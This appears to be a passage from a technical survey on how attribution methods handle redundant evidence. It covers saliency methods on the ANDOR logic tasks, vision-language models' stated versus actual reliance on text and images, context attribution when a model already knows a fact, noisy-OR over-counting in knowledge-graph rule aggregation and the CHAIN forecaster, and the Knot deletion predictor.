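In the bridge example, we assumed that the two passages are substitutes. To test an attribution method on a trained model, an experimenter has to build the redundancy into the task and then decide which scores would be correct. That decision is hard because different common rules give each of two exact substitutes a score of 1, ½ or 0.

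### Saturation and the gradient

Many attribution methods for neural networks start from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) used a small network to show why gradients can fail when inputs are redundant. The network computes min(1, x₁ + x₂), so its output stops rising once the inputs sum to 1. When both inputs are 1, a small change to either has no effect, so both gradients are 0. Setting one input to 0 has no effect either, so leave-one-out scores are also 0.

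Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its value on a reference input and passes the differences back to the inputs. If the reference is (0, 0), each input gets ½. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) proposes integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along the straight line from the reference to the actual input. This method also gives each input ½ here, because each gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second.

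Both results equal the Shapley value, so they also understate what a single input can do alone.

### Networks trained on AND and OR

A network that learns such a function from examples may compute it less neatly than a network written by hand. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2024) introduced ANDOR, a family of logical tasks for testing attribution methods on trained networks. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) extended the tests to 21 datasets and 14 methods.

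In most of these datasets, every input is true or false. One or more logical gates combine the inputs into a true or false output. Most datasets also contain inputs that do not affect the correct output, which serve as a baseline for comparison. The inputs are independent and the data cover every combination, so Schwenke and Atzmueller could list the smallest sets of inputs that determine each output.

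| Gate and output | Smallest sets that settle the output |
|---|---|
| OR, true | Any one true input |
| OR, false | All inputs together |
| AND, true | All inputs together |
| AND, false | Any one false input |

A true OR and a false AND therefore both have substitutes. The datasets also include XOR gates, which here are true when exactly one input is true. Showing that an XOR is true requires all the inputs, but any two true inputs are enough to show that it is false.

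Schwenke and Atzmueller trained small convolutional networks and two-layer transformers on these tasks. Their main results cover only the networks that classified every held-out example correctly. They expected the needed inputs to score higher than any irrelevant input.

KernelSHAP, SHAP-IQ and feature permutation change the inputs and observe the output. The LRP methods pass relevance back from the output, layer by layer, and some of them combine it with a transformer's attention weights. The Grad-CAM methods use gradients to weight a network's internal feature maps. Deconvolution passes a signal backwards through the network, much as gradient computation does.

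The table shows how often each method violated the expectation, averaged over the datasets with equal weight for true and false outputs. The first column counts examples in which a needed input scored below an irrelevant one. The second counts individual relevant inputs, including redundant ones, that scored below an irrelevant one.

| Method | Examples with a violation | Relevant inputs scored too low |
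|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 26% | 22% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 28% | 22% |
| Deconvolution | 32% | 25% |
| DeepLIFT | 32% | 26% |
| LRP-Rollout | 35% | 29% |
| Feature permutation | 35% | 28% |
| LRP-Transformer | 36% | 29% |
| KernelSHAP | 45% | 36% |
| LRP-Full | 46% | 39% |
| Grad-CAM | 46% | 39% |
| Attention | 48% | 43% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50% | 42% |
| SHAP-IQ | 52% | 35% |
| LRP-Transformer CLS | 53% | 44% |

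Even integrated gradients, the best method on this measure, failed on about a quarter of the examples. Schwenke and Atzmueller favored each method by handling negative scores in whichever of three ways gave it the fewest violations. The averages include the XOR tasks, which were hard for every method, so they are not failure rates for redundancy alone. Many methods did better on outputs where one input could substitute for another than on outputs that needed every input, but Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ had more trouble with redundant inputs.

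The right answer here is open to dispute. Schwenke and Atzmueller assume that at least one of two redundant inputs should score as relevant. But their written rule counts a violation if an input from any of the smallest sets scores too low. Each true input of a true OR forms such a set by itself, so the rule requires all of them to score high. This is much harder to meet by chance. If two true inputs and two irrelevant ones got random scores, at least one true input would beat both irrelevant ones half the time, but both true inputs would do so only one time in six.

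The results also depend on the reference input. When an OR is false, the expected answer credits all of its inputs. But if the reference also has every input false, nothing has changed, so DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and the Shapley value all give every input 0. These scores are sensible as measures of change from the reference, but they do not separate the needed inputs from the irrelevant ones.

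Finally, a faithful explanation has to describe the network, not just the task, and the list of needed inputs describes only the task. Schwenke and Atzmueller acknowledge that a network can classify every example correctly even if an irrelevant input slightly shifts its numerical output. An attribution method that gives such an input some credit may be describing the network correctly.

In a further test, researchers masked every input that scored no higher than the highest-scoring irrelevant input, then trained new networks on the masked data. These networks were often more accurate than the visible inputs should have allowed. The average gap between their accuracy and what logic alone could establish was 22 percentage points for integrated gradients and 54 for Grad-CAM++. When the comparison allowed for informed guesses about the masked inputs, the average gaps across methods fell to between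 4 and 21 points.

Schwenke and Atzmueller concluded that the pattern of masks revealed part of the answer. For example, if a method masked the second input only when an OR was true, a new network could learn to infer the OR's value from whether that input was masked. High accuracy after masking is therefore weak evidence that the remaining inputs contain the needed information.

They also tried second-order scores, which rate pairs of inputs and could in principle reveal that two inputs can replace each other. They averaged the scores over each dataset, used the averages as weights to classify examples, and checked how often these classifications matched the network's. Agreement was higher with pair scores than with single-input scores for all 14 methods, although the gain for LRP-Transformer was negligible. It rose from 60% to 76% for attention and from 51% to 67% for KernelSHAP.

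But only four of the methods produce pair scores of their own. Schwenke and Atzmueller copied the single scores from the other ten, including KernelSHAP, into a grid, so the improvement for those ten came from recording which input values occur together across the dataset. SHAP-IQ, which estimates interactions directly, improved only from 53% to 61%. These gains do not show that pair scores can identify substitutes in a single example.

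### Text, image, either or both

Another approach is to ask a model which inputs it relied on and then check its answer by withholding those inputs. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) did this with ten vision-language models, which accept both text and images. Eight were open-weight models with 2 to 35 billion parameters, and two were GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

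Each model received a text and an image, answered a question, and stated what it would have answered from each input alone. In separate runs, the model received only the text or only the image. Javadov and colleagues used the label EITHER when both single-input answers matched the joint answer, and BOTH when neither did. When only one matched, they attributed the joint answer to that input. They applied this rule once to the answers the model said it would give and once to the answers it actually gave.

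In the terms used here, EITHER means the inputs are substitutes, and BOTH means they are jointly necessary. The rule uses only the model's answers, so it can label inputs EITHER even if the model would be much less confident with one input than with two.

In the film task, the model identifies a film's genres from a plot summary and a poster. Two mathematical tasks present the same information in two forms. In one, the model sees a function as a formula and a plot, and determines whether it is even or odd. In the other, it sees a network as a matrix and a drawing, and finds the maximum flow. A fourth task splits six camera views of a driving scene into two halves. The table gives the percentage of answers in each category, pooled over the ten models.

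| Task | EITHER, stated | EITHER, actual | BOTH, stated | BOTH, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 28.6 | 19.6 | 14.3 | 38.0 |
| Even or odd function | 92.6 | 80.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Maximum flow | 88.3 | 54.6 | 2.1 | 10.9 |
| Driving scenes | 41.3 | 59.3 | 1.1 | 4.9 |

On the film task, the models needed both inputs much more often than they stated. On the maximum-flow task, they almost always described the matrix and the drawing as interchangeable, but their answers confirmed this only about half the time. On the driving questions, the two halves of the cameras were interchangeable (EITHER) more often than the models stated. These are overall shares, so even if the stated and observed percentages matched, that would not prove that a model was right about individual questions.

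The matrix and the drawing of a maximum-flow problem contain the same information, but most models do better with the matrix. GPT-5.6 Terra solved 81% of the problems with the matrix alone, 39% with the drawing alone and 63% with both. Some of the drop from 81% to 63% may come from answers that could not be scored and were counted as wrong. Noisy-OR cannot represent such a drop, because adding a cause never lowers its output.

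Javadov and colleagues also gave models one of two inputs and asked what they would answer if they had both. For the median combination of model and withheld input, the model predicted that its answer would change for 10% of films, but it changed for 70%. For maximum flow, the figures were 0% and 34%. Across 80 combinations of model, task and withheld input, answers changed more often than predicted in 78 and exactly as often as predicted in the other two.

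Part of this gap comes from the prompt, which told models to repeat their answer if the missing input would add nothing. When Javadov and colleagues removed that instruction for two of the models, the rate of predicted changes on the film task rose from 10% to 32%, still less than half the actual rate of 69%.

This study treats what the model does when an input is withheld as the correct answer. That fits the definition of faithfulness, but it assumes that answers change because of the evidence. On the film task, adding or dropping a single genre counts as a change. Switching between the two prompt wordings changed the open-weight models' answers to about 60% of single-input film questions. With the wording fixed, restoring the missing input changed about 61%. Much of the change may therefore come from unstable answers rather than from the poster or the plot summary. The models still predicted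 far fewer changes than occurred.

For the driving questions, the dataset provides a different standard by identifying the camera that shows the answer. When the rule named just one half of the cameras, that half included the identified camera in 97% of cases based on the models' stated answers and 87% based on their actual answers. By this standard, the models' statements were more accurate than the behavior used to grade them. A model can give the same answer without seeing the decisive camera, perhaps by guessing, in which case EITHER correctly describes its behavior but not where the evidence is.

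Prior knowledge creates a similar problem. Given only a film's title, Qwen3.5 35B-A3B still reached 93% of the genre score it got with the plot summary and poster.

### When the model already knows the fact

A fact stored in a model's weights can substitute for a passage that states it, but deleting text from the prompt cannot remove the stored fact. In a noisy-OR model, this knowledge acts as the leak. Suppose a passage leads to the right answer with probability 0.9. The passage raises the probability of that answer from 0.10 to 0.91 when the leak is 0.1, but only from 0.80 to 0.98 when the leak is 0.8. The same passage's effect therefore falls from 0.81 to 0.18.

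Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, varied this stored knowledge by fine-tuning language models on cybersecurity documents, then tested them on multiple-choice questions. The training greatly increased the leak, raising accuracy without any passages in the prompt from 42% to 77% for Llama-3-8B and from 54% to 97% for Qwen3-8B.

Each of the 1,987 questions came with six passages, three from the training documents and three from documents held out of fine-tuning. The researchers compared ContextCite with three other attribution methods. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out scores. TracLLM searches groups of passages, measuring their effects both alone and when removed from the full context. TokenShapley compares the model's internal representations of the response and the passages.

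ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM all measure the probability of the response. Their scores fell after fine-tuning, as expected if the leak had grown. TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly.

The methods also ranked the passages differently after fine-tuning. Trinh and colleagues compared each method's rankings from before and after, using an agreement score that gives the top places the most weight and equals 1 when the rankings are identical. The scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. Two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.32 on average, so the lowest scores were barely above chance.

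Trinh and colleagues regard these changes as errors because they think a passage that supports the correct answer should keep its score whether or not the model already knows the fact. This is reasonable for someone looking for evidence to verify an answer, since a system that discards low-scoring passages might discard the one that confirms it. But it conflicts with the contributive attribution they also adopt, under which a passage's score should fall if the passage makes less difference to a model that knows the fact. Low agreement between the two rankings may therefore mean that a method is tracking a real change in the model.

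Trinh and colleagues then tested whether the scores could identify the source of the knowledge. None of the methods labels sources, so the team added rules for converting scores into labels. With AttriBoT and TokenShapley, for instance, a passage with at least an average share of the total score counted as knowledge from the context, and any other passage counted as stored knowledge. Half the passages belonged to each group, so random labels would be right 50% of the time. The best result was 52%, from TokenShapley on Llama-3-8B.

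This result shows that the scores do not identify a passage's origin under these rules, but the test itself is debatable. A low score can mean that the model already knew the fact or that the passage was irrelevant, and the rules treat both cases as stored knowledge. The correct label also depends only on whether the passage came from the training documents, not on whether the model used its memory for that answer. The model may also have known facts from the other documents before fine-tuning.

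Redundancy within the context complicates another of the study's measures. This measure has two parts: the share of the full context's benefit that the top-ranked passage provides by itself, and the share lost when that passage is removed. For ContextCite on the original Qwen3-32B, the top passage alone provided 57% of the benefit, but removing it reduced the benefit by only 7%. We would expect this if other passages could replace it.

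Trinh and colleagues combine the two figures by taking the square root of their product, which gives 0.20. If two passages were exact substitutes, the second figure and the combined score would both be 0, whichever passage the method ranked first. A low score can therefore result from redundant evidence or from a poor choice of passage.

As in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' own tests, ContextCite predicted the effects of random deletions well, with a rank correlation of 0.97 for Llama-3-8B on one question-answering dataset. This kind of test cannot show whether a passage had little effect because it was irrelevant or because the model had already learned the fact.

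Running the model without any passages helps with this problem because it measures the leak directly. If noisy-OR describes the model well, dividing a passage's effect by 1 − λ recovers its strength. In the example with a leak of 0.8, this gives 0.18 / 0.2 = 0.9, the same as with the smaller leak. But the correction becomes unreliable when the model can answer nearly every question without passages. If the leak were 0.97, which is the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B's accuracy without passages, an error of 0.01 in the measured effect would change the estimated strength by about 0.33.

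## Prediction rules that repeat each other: where noisy-OR over-counts

In the earlier examples, noisy-OR was a guess about how a model responds to evidence. Some systems compute their predictions with noisy-OR, so a noisy-OR explanation is faithful to them by construction. But the predictions can still be wrong, and they will be too confident if several pieces of evidence repeat each other.

### Completing a knowledge graph with rules

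A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw). Most have gaps, and a program can fill some of these gaps with rules learned from the existing facts. *On the Aggregation of Rules for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Betz, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2023) gives three example rules about employers. A person may work for a company if she interned there, if the company is in the same place as her university, or if it cooperates with her university.

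Each rule has a confidence, the share of its predictions that are correct on the training graph. The three rules here have confidences of 0.64, 0.44 and 0.41. A rule fires for a candidate fact when its conditions hold. The rules that fire serve as the explanation, because a user can read them and check the facts behind them.

If all three rules fire for Anna and Google, the system must combine three confidences into one score. The maximum is 0.64, and noisy-OR gives 0.88. For Lisa, only the two university rules fire, so the maximum is 0.44 and noisy-OR gives 0.67. Betz and colleagues note that these two rules seem to rest on similar reasons, since a university is more likely to cooperate with nearby companies. Noisy-OR may therefore count one reason twice in Lisa's score.

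### Two near-duplicates and a third rule

Suppose three rules, each with a confidence of 0.5, predict that a man speaks English. The first fires because the graph lists him as married to an English speaker, the second because it lists an English speaker as married to him, and the third because he works in London. *SAFRAN* (Ott, Meilicke and Samwald, 2021) gives the first two as an example of hidden redundancy, since the symmetry of marriage is not built into a program.

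| Method | Score | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy-OR | 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875 | All three rules are right or wrong independently |
| Group the marriage rules, then noisy-OR | 1 − 0.5² = 0.75 | The marriage rules are right on the same occasions, and the job rule is independent of them |
| Maximum | 0.5 | All three rules are right on the same occasions |

The choice of method can change which language ranks first. If a single rule with a confidence of 0.8 predicts that he speaks French, noisy-OR ranks English first, while the other two methods rank French first.

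Near-duplicates may still disagree occasionally. If the correlation between the two marriage rules is ρ, both are wrong with probability 0.25 + 0.25ρ. The chance that at least one of the three rules is right is then

1 − 0.5 × (0.25 + 0.25ρ) = 0.875 − 0.125ρ.

Noisy-OR overestimates by 0.125ρ and grouping underestimates by 0.125(1 − ρ), so grouping is more accurate when the correlation ρ exceeds 0.5.

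### When noisy-OR is correct

Betz and colleagues treat each rule as a true-or-false variable and use its confidence as the probability that it is true. A candidate fact holds if at least one of the rules that predict it is true. If the rules are mutually independent, noisy-OR gives the exact probability that the fact holds.

The maximum is correct at the opposite extreme, when every pair of rules has the highest correlation that their confidences allow. The weaker rule is then true only when the stronger one is. For confidences of 0.64 and 0.44, the highest possible correlation is about 0.66. It cannot be 1 because one rule is true more often than the other.

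Mutual independence is a stronger condition than independence within each pair. Suppose two rules with confidence 0.5 are independent, and a third is true exactly when one of them is true and the other false. Any two of the three are then independent, but all three are false a quarter of the time. The correct score is therefore 0.75, but noisy-OR gives 0.875, and checking the rules one pair at a time would not reveal the error.

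Noisy-OR can also over-count when the rules are unrelated, because a rule's confidence includes predictions that are correct for other reasons. If 30% of the people in a graph speak English, a rule that predicts English for everyone born in an odd-numbered year has a confidence of about 0.3. A second irrelevant rule, based on surnames, has about the same confidence. Noisy-OR combines them into 0.51, although neither rule provides evidence about which languages a person speaks. This is the base-rate problem that Henrion corrected in his apple-tree network.

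Noisy-OR shares its assumption that rules are independent with ProbLog, a programming language for logical rules with probabilities attached. ProbLog computes a fact's probability by adding up the probabilities of all the combinations of true rules from which the fact follows. Betz and colleagues proved that this total equals noisy-OR if each derivation may use only one rule.

Full ProbLog also lets one rule build on another's conclusion. It might infer that Anna was an intern at Google, and use that to infer that she works there. This adds ways to derive a fact, so ProbLog's probability is never lower than noisy-OR's. Chaining rules doesn't correct the over-counting from duplicate rules, and Betz and colleagues think it takes too much computation for graphs with millions of rules.

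### Noisy-OR against the maximum

Betz and colleagues compared the methods on four standard knowledge graphs with between 14,505 and 123,182 entities. They hid one end of each test fact, as in "Anna works for ?", and had each method rank the candidate answers. They measured performance by mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 when the correct answer comes first, ½ when it comes second, and so on. The rules in the table came from AnyBURL, a program that learned about 5 million rules for FB15k-237 alone.

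| Method | FB15k-237 | WNRR | Codex-M | Yago3-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.321 | 0.482 | 0.309 | 0.477 |
| Maximum with tie-breaking | 0.331 | 0.497 | 0.317 | 0.566 |
| Noisy-OR, all rules | 0.333 | 0.446 | 0.290 | 0.456 |
| Noisy-OR, five strongest rules | 0.347 | 0.499 | 0.317 | 0.560 |
| Noisy-OR, tuned number of rules | 0.349 | 0.499 | 0.326 | 0.568 |
| SAFRAN | 0.357 | 0.502 | 0.325 | 0.564 |

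Noisy-OR over all the rules did worse than the plain maximum on three of the four graphs. Limiting it to the five most confident rules that fire for each candidate improved it on all four. This fits the view that the weaker rules mostly repeat the stronger ones, although two of the top five may still duplicate each other. The tuned version uses separate validation data to choose the number of rules for each relation.

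Tie-breaking also made a large difference, especially on Yago3-10. When two candidates have the same best rule, this method compares their second-best rules, then their third-best, so it uses the additional rules without adding up their confidences.

Plain noisy-OR did better against the plain maximum with rules from another program, AMIE3, which learned far fewer of them. It scored higher on three of the four graphs, with 0.284 against 0.236 on FB15k-237. One likely reason is that fewer rules fire for each candidate, so less evidence is counted twice. But on every graph, the best score with AMIE3's rules was lower than the best with AnyBURL's.

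All these metrics depend only on the order of the candidates, so inflating every candidate's score without changing the order would not change them. The results therefore show that noisy-OR inflates some candidates more than others, but they don't show how far its scores are from the true probabilities.

### Grouping rules before combining them

SAFRAN groups redundant rules, takes the maximum within each group and combines the groups by noisy-OR. Ott and colleagues illustrate why with the rule that people speak the language of the country they live in. AnyBURL might learn the general rule with a confidence of 0.9, a version about John with 0.7, and a version about English with 0.6. All three predict that John speaks English because he lives in the UK, yet noisy-OR raises the score to 0.988, while taking the maximum leaves it at 0.9.

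Other duplicates look less alike. One rule might predict that people live where their uncle lives, and another that they live where a parent's brother lives. SAFRAN has no list of such equivalences, so it compares the facts that the rules predict. It divides the number of facts that both rules predict by the number that at least one predicts, a ratio called the Jaccard index. It then groups rules whose index exceeds a threshold. The method reduces to the maximum at a threshold of 0 and to noisy-OR at a threshold of 1.

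No single threshold works in every case. If a general rule predicts 100 facts and a special case predicts only 25 of those, their index is just 0.25, even though the special case predicts nothing new. SAFRAN therefore searches for separate thresholds for each relation and each end of the fact, and its more thorough version also does so for each combination of rule types. It keeps the thresholds that rank validation facts best.

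In Ott and colleagues' own tests, grouping did better than both alternatives on all three graphs.

| Method | FB15k-237 | WNRR | Yago3-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy-OR | 0.342 | 0.454 | 0.524 |
| Maximum with tie-breaking | 0.355 | 0.494 | 0.559 |
| Better of the two for each relation | 0.363 | 0.497 | 0.560 |
| SAFRAN, thorough search | 0.389 | 0.502 | 0.564 |

SAFRAN's score on FB15k-237 is higher here than the 0.357 in the previous table. Betz and colleagues used results from a newer version of AnyBURL, which does not exploit a quirk in that dataset's split into training and test facts.

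The third row helps separate the effect of grouping from that of tuning. Its method groups no rules and uses validation data only to choose between noisy-OR and the maximum for each relation. On FB15k-237, this choice accounts for 0.008 of SAFRAN's gain of 0.034 over the maximum. On the other two graphs, SAFRAN's whole gain is less than 0.01. Ott and colleagues think that the rules for those graphs may be less redundant, or that the validation sets were too small to find good thresholds.

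In the same comparison, noisy-OR did better than the maximum on the validation data for 93 of the 223 relations in FB15k-237 when the missing entity was the subject of the fact. For these relations, ignoring the additional support apparently did more harm than counting some of it twice.

Groups could also make explanations easier to read by presenting each reason once. For Bryan Adams's genre, the maximum ranked heavy metal first and the correct answer, pop rock, third. SAFRAN ranked pop rock first by combining several groups of rules. But a group is not always a recognizable reason. For the relation "is affiliated to" in Yago3-10, one group contained 787,452 of the 884,196 rules.

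The grouping is also slow. Betz and colleagues report that SAFRAN takes about 24 hours on FB15k-237, compared with 1.5 minutes for noisy-OR over the five strongest rules.

Measuring overlap in predictions can also miss redundancy. An earlier paper on SAFRAN, *Scalable and interpretable rule-based link prediction for large heterogeneous knowledge graphs* (2020), calls the Jaccard index a good indicator, but an imperfect one because the graphs are incomplete. Suppose a graph records most marriages in only one direction. The two marriage rules then fire for mostly different people, so they share few predictions and end up in separate groups. For a couple recorded in both directions, both rules fire, and noisy-OR counts the marriage twice.

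### Causal chains in forecasting

*CHAIN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar repair to forecasts on yes-or-no questions. A language model reads source documents and extracts causal links between entities. Each link has a strength between 0 and 1 and a label that says whether it causes, enables or prevents its effect. The system, also called CHAIN, then looks for chains of up to four links that end at an entity relevant to the question. A chain's score is the product of its links' strengths, adjusted for the age of the evidence and its distance from that entity.

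Each chain counts for or against the event, and a preventing link reverses its direction. Within each direction, CHAIN goes through the chains from highest to lowest score and keeps one only if the Jaccard index between its links and those of every chain already kept is at most 0.5. Keeping the strongest of several overlapping chains has the same effect as SAFRAN's maximum within a group. In tests on four datasets, this step reduced the average number of chains from 30.8 to 13.3.

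Noisy-OR then combines the remaining chains into a score p⁺ for the event and a score p⁻ against it. The odds of the event are

[(1 + p⁺) / (1 − p⁺)] ÷ [(1 + p⁻) / (1 − p⁻)],

so the probability is ½ when there is no evidence or when the two sides are equally strong. Finally, CHAIN averages this causal estimate with the language model's own forecast, giving the causal estimate a weight of at most 0.6.

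Liu and colleagues state as a proposition that removing overlapping chains can eliminate the inflation those chains cause in noisy-OR. Let p be the noisy-OR score of the chains that remain in one direction, and let η be the product of (1 − score) over the chains removed. Without the removal, the score would be higher by

(1 − p)(1 − η),

which is at most the sum of the removed scores. In the example with two marriage rules, p is 0.75 and η is 0.5, so the formula gives the inflation of 0.125 found above.

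This calculation gives the drop in score whichever chains are removed, even if they were independent evidence, so it doesn't show that the lower score is closer to the truth. That conclusion depends on assuming that shared links identify the redundant chains and that the chains left in each direction are approximately independent.

The experiments leave the same question open. Liu and colleagues tested CHAIN with and without its noisy-OR component on eight datasets of 128 questions each, using DeepSeek-V3 as the language model. Without the component, the calibration error (the average gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies) rose on every dataset, from an average of 8.1 to 10.4 percentage points. Average accuracy fell from 70.0% to 68.5%, a difference of 16 questions out of 1,024. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing overlapping chains, so some or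 all of the benefit may come from using causal evidence, whether or not the overlapping chains are removed. For 49% of the questions, CHAIN found no usable chain and relied entirely on the language model.

Another of their tests raises doubts about the probabilities that go into the noisy-OR. Shuffling the strengths among the links changed average accuracy by only 0.1 points and calibration error by 0.03, while reversing the direction of every link lowered accuracy by 5.4 points. The forecasts therefore seem to depend much more on the structure of the chains than on the links' strengths.

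### When overlap goes undetected

Chains can depend on the same uncertain claim and still pass CHAIN's overlap test. Suppose ten chains have two links each. Their first links are all different and certain, and they share the same last link, which has a strength of 0.3. This example leaves out the adjustments for age and distance. Any two chains have three distinct links between them and share one, so their Jaccard index is ⅓ and CHAIN keeps all ten.

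If the shared link is wrong, all ten chains fail together, so the correct score for this side is 0.3, but noisy-OR gives 1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 0.97. With no evidence against the event, the causal estimate is then 0.99 instead of 0.65. A threshold of 0.3, the lowest that Liu and colleagues tried, would catch these duplicates. It would miss three-link chains that share only the last link, because their index is ⅕.

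Chains can also be redundant without sharing any links. If two articles rewrite the same press release, the language model may extract differently worded entities from each, and the resulting chains will have an index of 0. CHAIN also gives a statement more weight when more records contain it, without checking whether those records are independent. By default, this bonus is 0.02 for a statement in one record and 0.24 for a statement in ten, on a scale that ends at 1. Ten reprints of a press release can therefore strengthen a chain before the overlap test begins.

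The scores can approach certainty quickly, as in Liu and colleagues' forecast of whether IBM would launch a product or service called "Sovereign Core" by the end of February 2026. After removing overlapping chains, CHAIN still had 34 chains for the launch and 5 against, and its causal estimate was 0.99999. IBM did launch it, but one correct forecast cannot justify that much confidence.

Leaving out the five opposing chains, 34 independent chains with a score of 0.27 each would produce this estimate. If the 34 chains came from four independent lines of evidence, grouping them would give p⁺ = 0.72 and a causal estimate of 0.86. Duplicates would also affect the last step, because CHAIN gives the causal estimate more weight when there are more chains. With 39 chains, the weight reached its maximum of 0.6, and averaging with the language model's 0.60 gave a final forecast of 0.84. With four chains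 of the same strength, all supporting the launch, the default settings would lower the weight to about 0.32 and the forecast to 0.68.

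## Knot: predicting how a question-answering model reacts to removed evidence

Knot, which Tong and colleagues introduced in May 2026, applies noisy-OR to removed evidence, whereas CHAIN and the rule-based systems apply it to evidence that is present. Measuring leave-one-out scores by deletion takes a new call to the question-answering model for every passage, and the calls must be repeated whenever the passages change. Knot is trained on such deletions in advance. It then takes a question and its passages and predicts how much the answer would change if any chosen group of passages were removed, without further calls to the question-answering model.

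Tong and colleagues designed Knot with redundancy in mind. They argue that additive scores count a fact twice when two passages state it, and that noisy-OR avoids this by levelling off. But as the bridge example showed, the effect of substitutes levels off as we add them and grows as we remove them. Knot predicts the effects of removal well, so either its results have some other explanation or its formula contains something that reverses the curve.

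### The units and the label

Each question comes with a pool of units from up to four sources. If the dataset supplies a text, its sentences or short fragments become units. A search that doesn't use the correct answer adds five Wikipedia passages. A language model then writes subquestions and brief statements of what one would need to know. On average, a test question has 10.9 units, with 1.3 from a supplied text, 5.0 from Wikipedia and 4.6 from the language model. Most units are one or two sentences long.

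The questions come from five datasets. MMLU, MedQA and TruthfulQA are multiple-choice tests of general knowledge, medicine and common misconceptions, respectively. SQuAD and HotpotQA ask for short answers based on a supplied text, and HotpotQA questions usually require combining two facts. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B answers all the questions. Tong and colleagues kept only questions that it answered correctly with every unit present.

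For each question, they removed up to 12 different subsets of units and compared the new answer with the original one. The label for a removed subset R is

S(R) = 0.4 × (loss of correctness) + 0.6 × (change in the answer),

where both parts lie between 0 and 1. A correct answer that turns into a different, wrong one gets a label of 1. An answer that changes in meaning but still passes as correct gets 0.6, and an unchanged answer gets 0. Fixed rules grade most answers, and a language model judges the uncertain ones.

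In the bridge example, either the encyclopedia entry or the newspaper article is enough for the answer "1932", so the label would be 0 for removing one of them and 1 for removing both.

### From removed units to a prediction

Knot first uses a small language model with fixed weights to turn each unit, together with the question, into a vector. A three-layer transformer then adjusts each vector based on the other units in the pool. Knot also adds simple features, such as a unit's length, its word overlap with the question and measures of redundancy within the pool. So the numbers for the encyclopedia entry can depend on whether the newspaper article is also in the pool.

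From the adjusted vector, Knot computes a gate zᵢ between 0 and 1 that measures how useful unit i is. It also computes 30 numbers bᵢᵣ that measure how strongly the unit covers each of 30 latent factors, which are learned quantities with no assigned meaning. Units with the same information are meant to cover the same factors. Knot multiplies the gate by each coverage number to get the gated coverage aᵢᵣ = zᵢ·bᵢᵣ.

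The prediction for a removed subset R then takes three steps:

vᵣ(R) = 1 − ∏ (1 − aᵢᵣ), multiplied over the units i in R

κ(R) = Σ wᵣ·vᵣ(R), summed over the 30 factors

Ŝ(R) = σ(γ · logit κ(R))

The first line is a noisy-OR for each factor. The second is a weighted average, with positive weights wᵣ that sum to 1. The third is a calibration, in which logit κ is log(κ / (1 − κ)) and σ is the inverse of that function. The calibration is equivalent to κ^γ / (κ^γ + (1 − κ)^γ). The weights and γ are learned, and their values are the same for every question.

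Suppose two units each have a gate of 0.8 and cover the same factor with strength 0.5, so each has a gated coverage of 0.4. If that factor has all the weight and γ is 1, Knot predicts an effect of 0.40 for removing one unit and 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 for removing both. A γ above 1 pushes predictions below ½ towards 0 and those above ½ towards 1.

Training adjusts all these parts to reduce the squared difference between predictions and labels.

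### How Knot scores a single unit

The same formulas can score a single unit, treated as a removed subset of size one. Tong and colleagues found that this leaves the ranking of units under-constrained, so they added a separate rank head that computes a second score from the unit's vector. The final score is the average of the two.

To guide the ranking, they give each unit a hint, which is the average label of the sampled subsets that contain it. This requires no extra model calls, but the hint doesn't measure the effect of removing the unit alone, which is how they define dependence. Suppose the bridge question has only three sampled removals. Removing the encyclopedia entry alone gets a label of 0, removing the newspaper article alone gets 0, and removing both along with the passage about tolls gets 1. The hints are then ½ for the entry, ½ for the article and 1 for the irrelevant passage.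 More random removals would correct this, but with at most 12 per question, such errors can remain.

The hints do help with redundant evidence, because they give some credit to the entry and the article, which both have leave-one-out scores of 0. Knot's final score should therefore be read as a ranking of the units and not as the predicted drop from removing one of them.

The two goals also compete somewhat. In a version of Knot without the rank head, dropping one of the hint-based training terms lowered the average error on subsets from 0.212 to 0.203, below the final model's 0.211.

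### Results

Tong and colleagues measured the average absolute difference between predicted and actual labels. They ran the methods that need more computation on a sample of 500 test questions. The table gives the number of calls for a question with 12 units.

| Method | Extra calls per question | Error, full test set | Error, sample | Rank correlation, sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of units removed | 0 | 0.387 | 0.388 | 0.444 |
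| Decision trees on word features | 0 | 0.277 | 0.274 | 0.613 |
| Ranking by a language model | 1 | | 0.399 | 0.479 |
| Leave-one-out | 13 | | 0.394 | 0.262 |
| Shapley values, 4 samples | 49 | | 0.273 | 0.569 |
| Shapley values, 16 samples | 193 | | 0.272 | 0.577 |
| Knot | 0 | 0.211 | 0.206 | 0.715 |

Leave-one-out scores did badly even though they come from actual deletions. Redundancy is one plausible reason, since each of two copies scores 0 and the scores don't show the effect of deleting both. *Cited but Unused* (2026) describes the same weakness in a test of whether deletion can identify where a claim in an answer came from. Leave-one-out scores had an AUROC of 0.541 to 0.667 across six models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ContextCite, with 64 random deletions per claim, had an AUROC of 0.507 on the one model tested. According to the paper, a model can produce the same value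 from its remaining sources or from memory, so the drop is small whichever source it used.

The Shapley values are more informative about the limits of additive scores. Using four times as many samples lowered their error by only 0.001, so sampling noise was probably not the main problem. But Tong and colleagues do not state how they turned the scores of single units into predictions for subsets, and the errors depend on that step. Knot also trained on thousands of labels from the same datasets, an advantage that leave-one-out and Shapley scores lacked.

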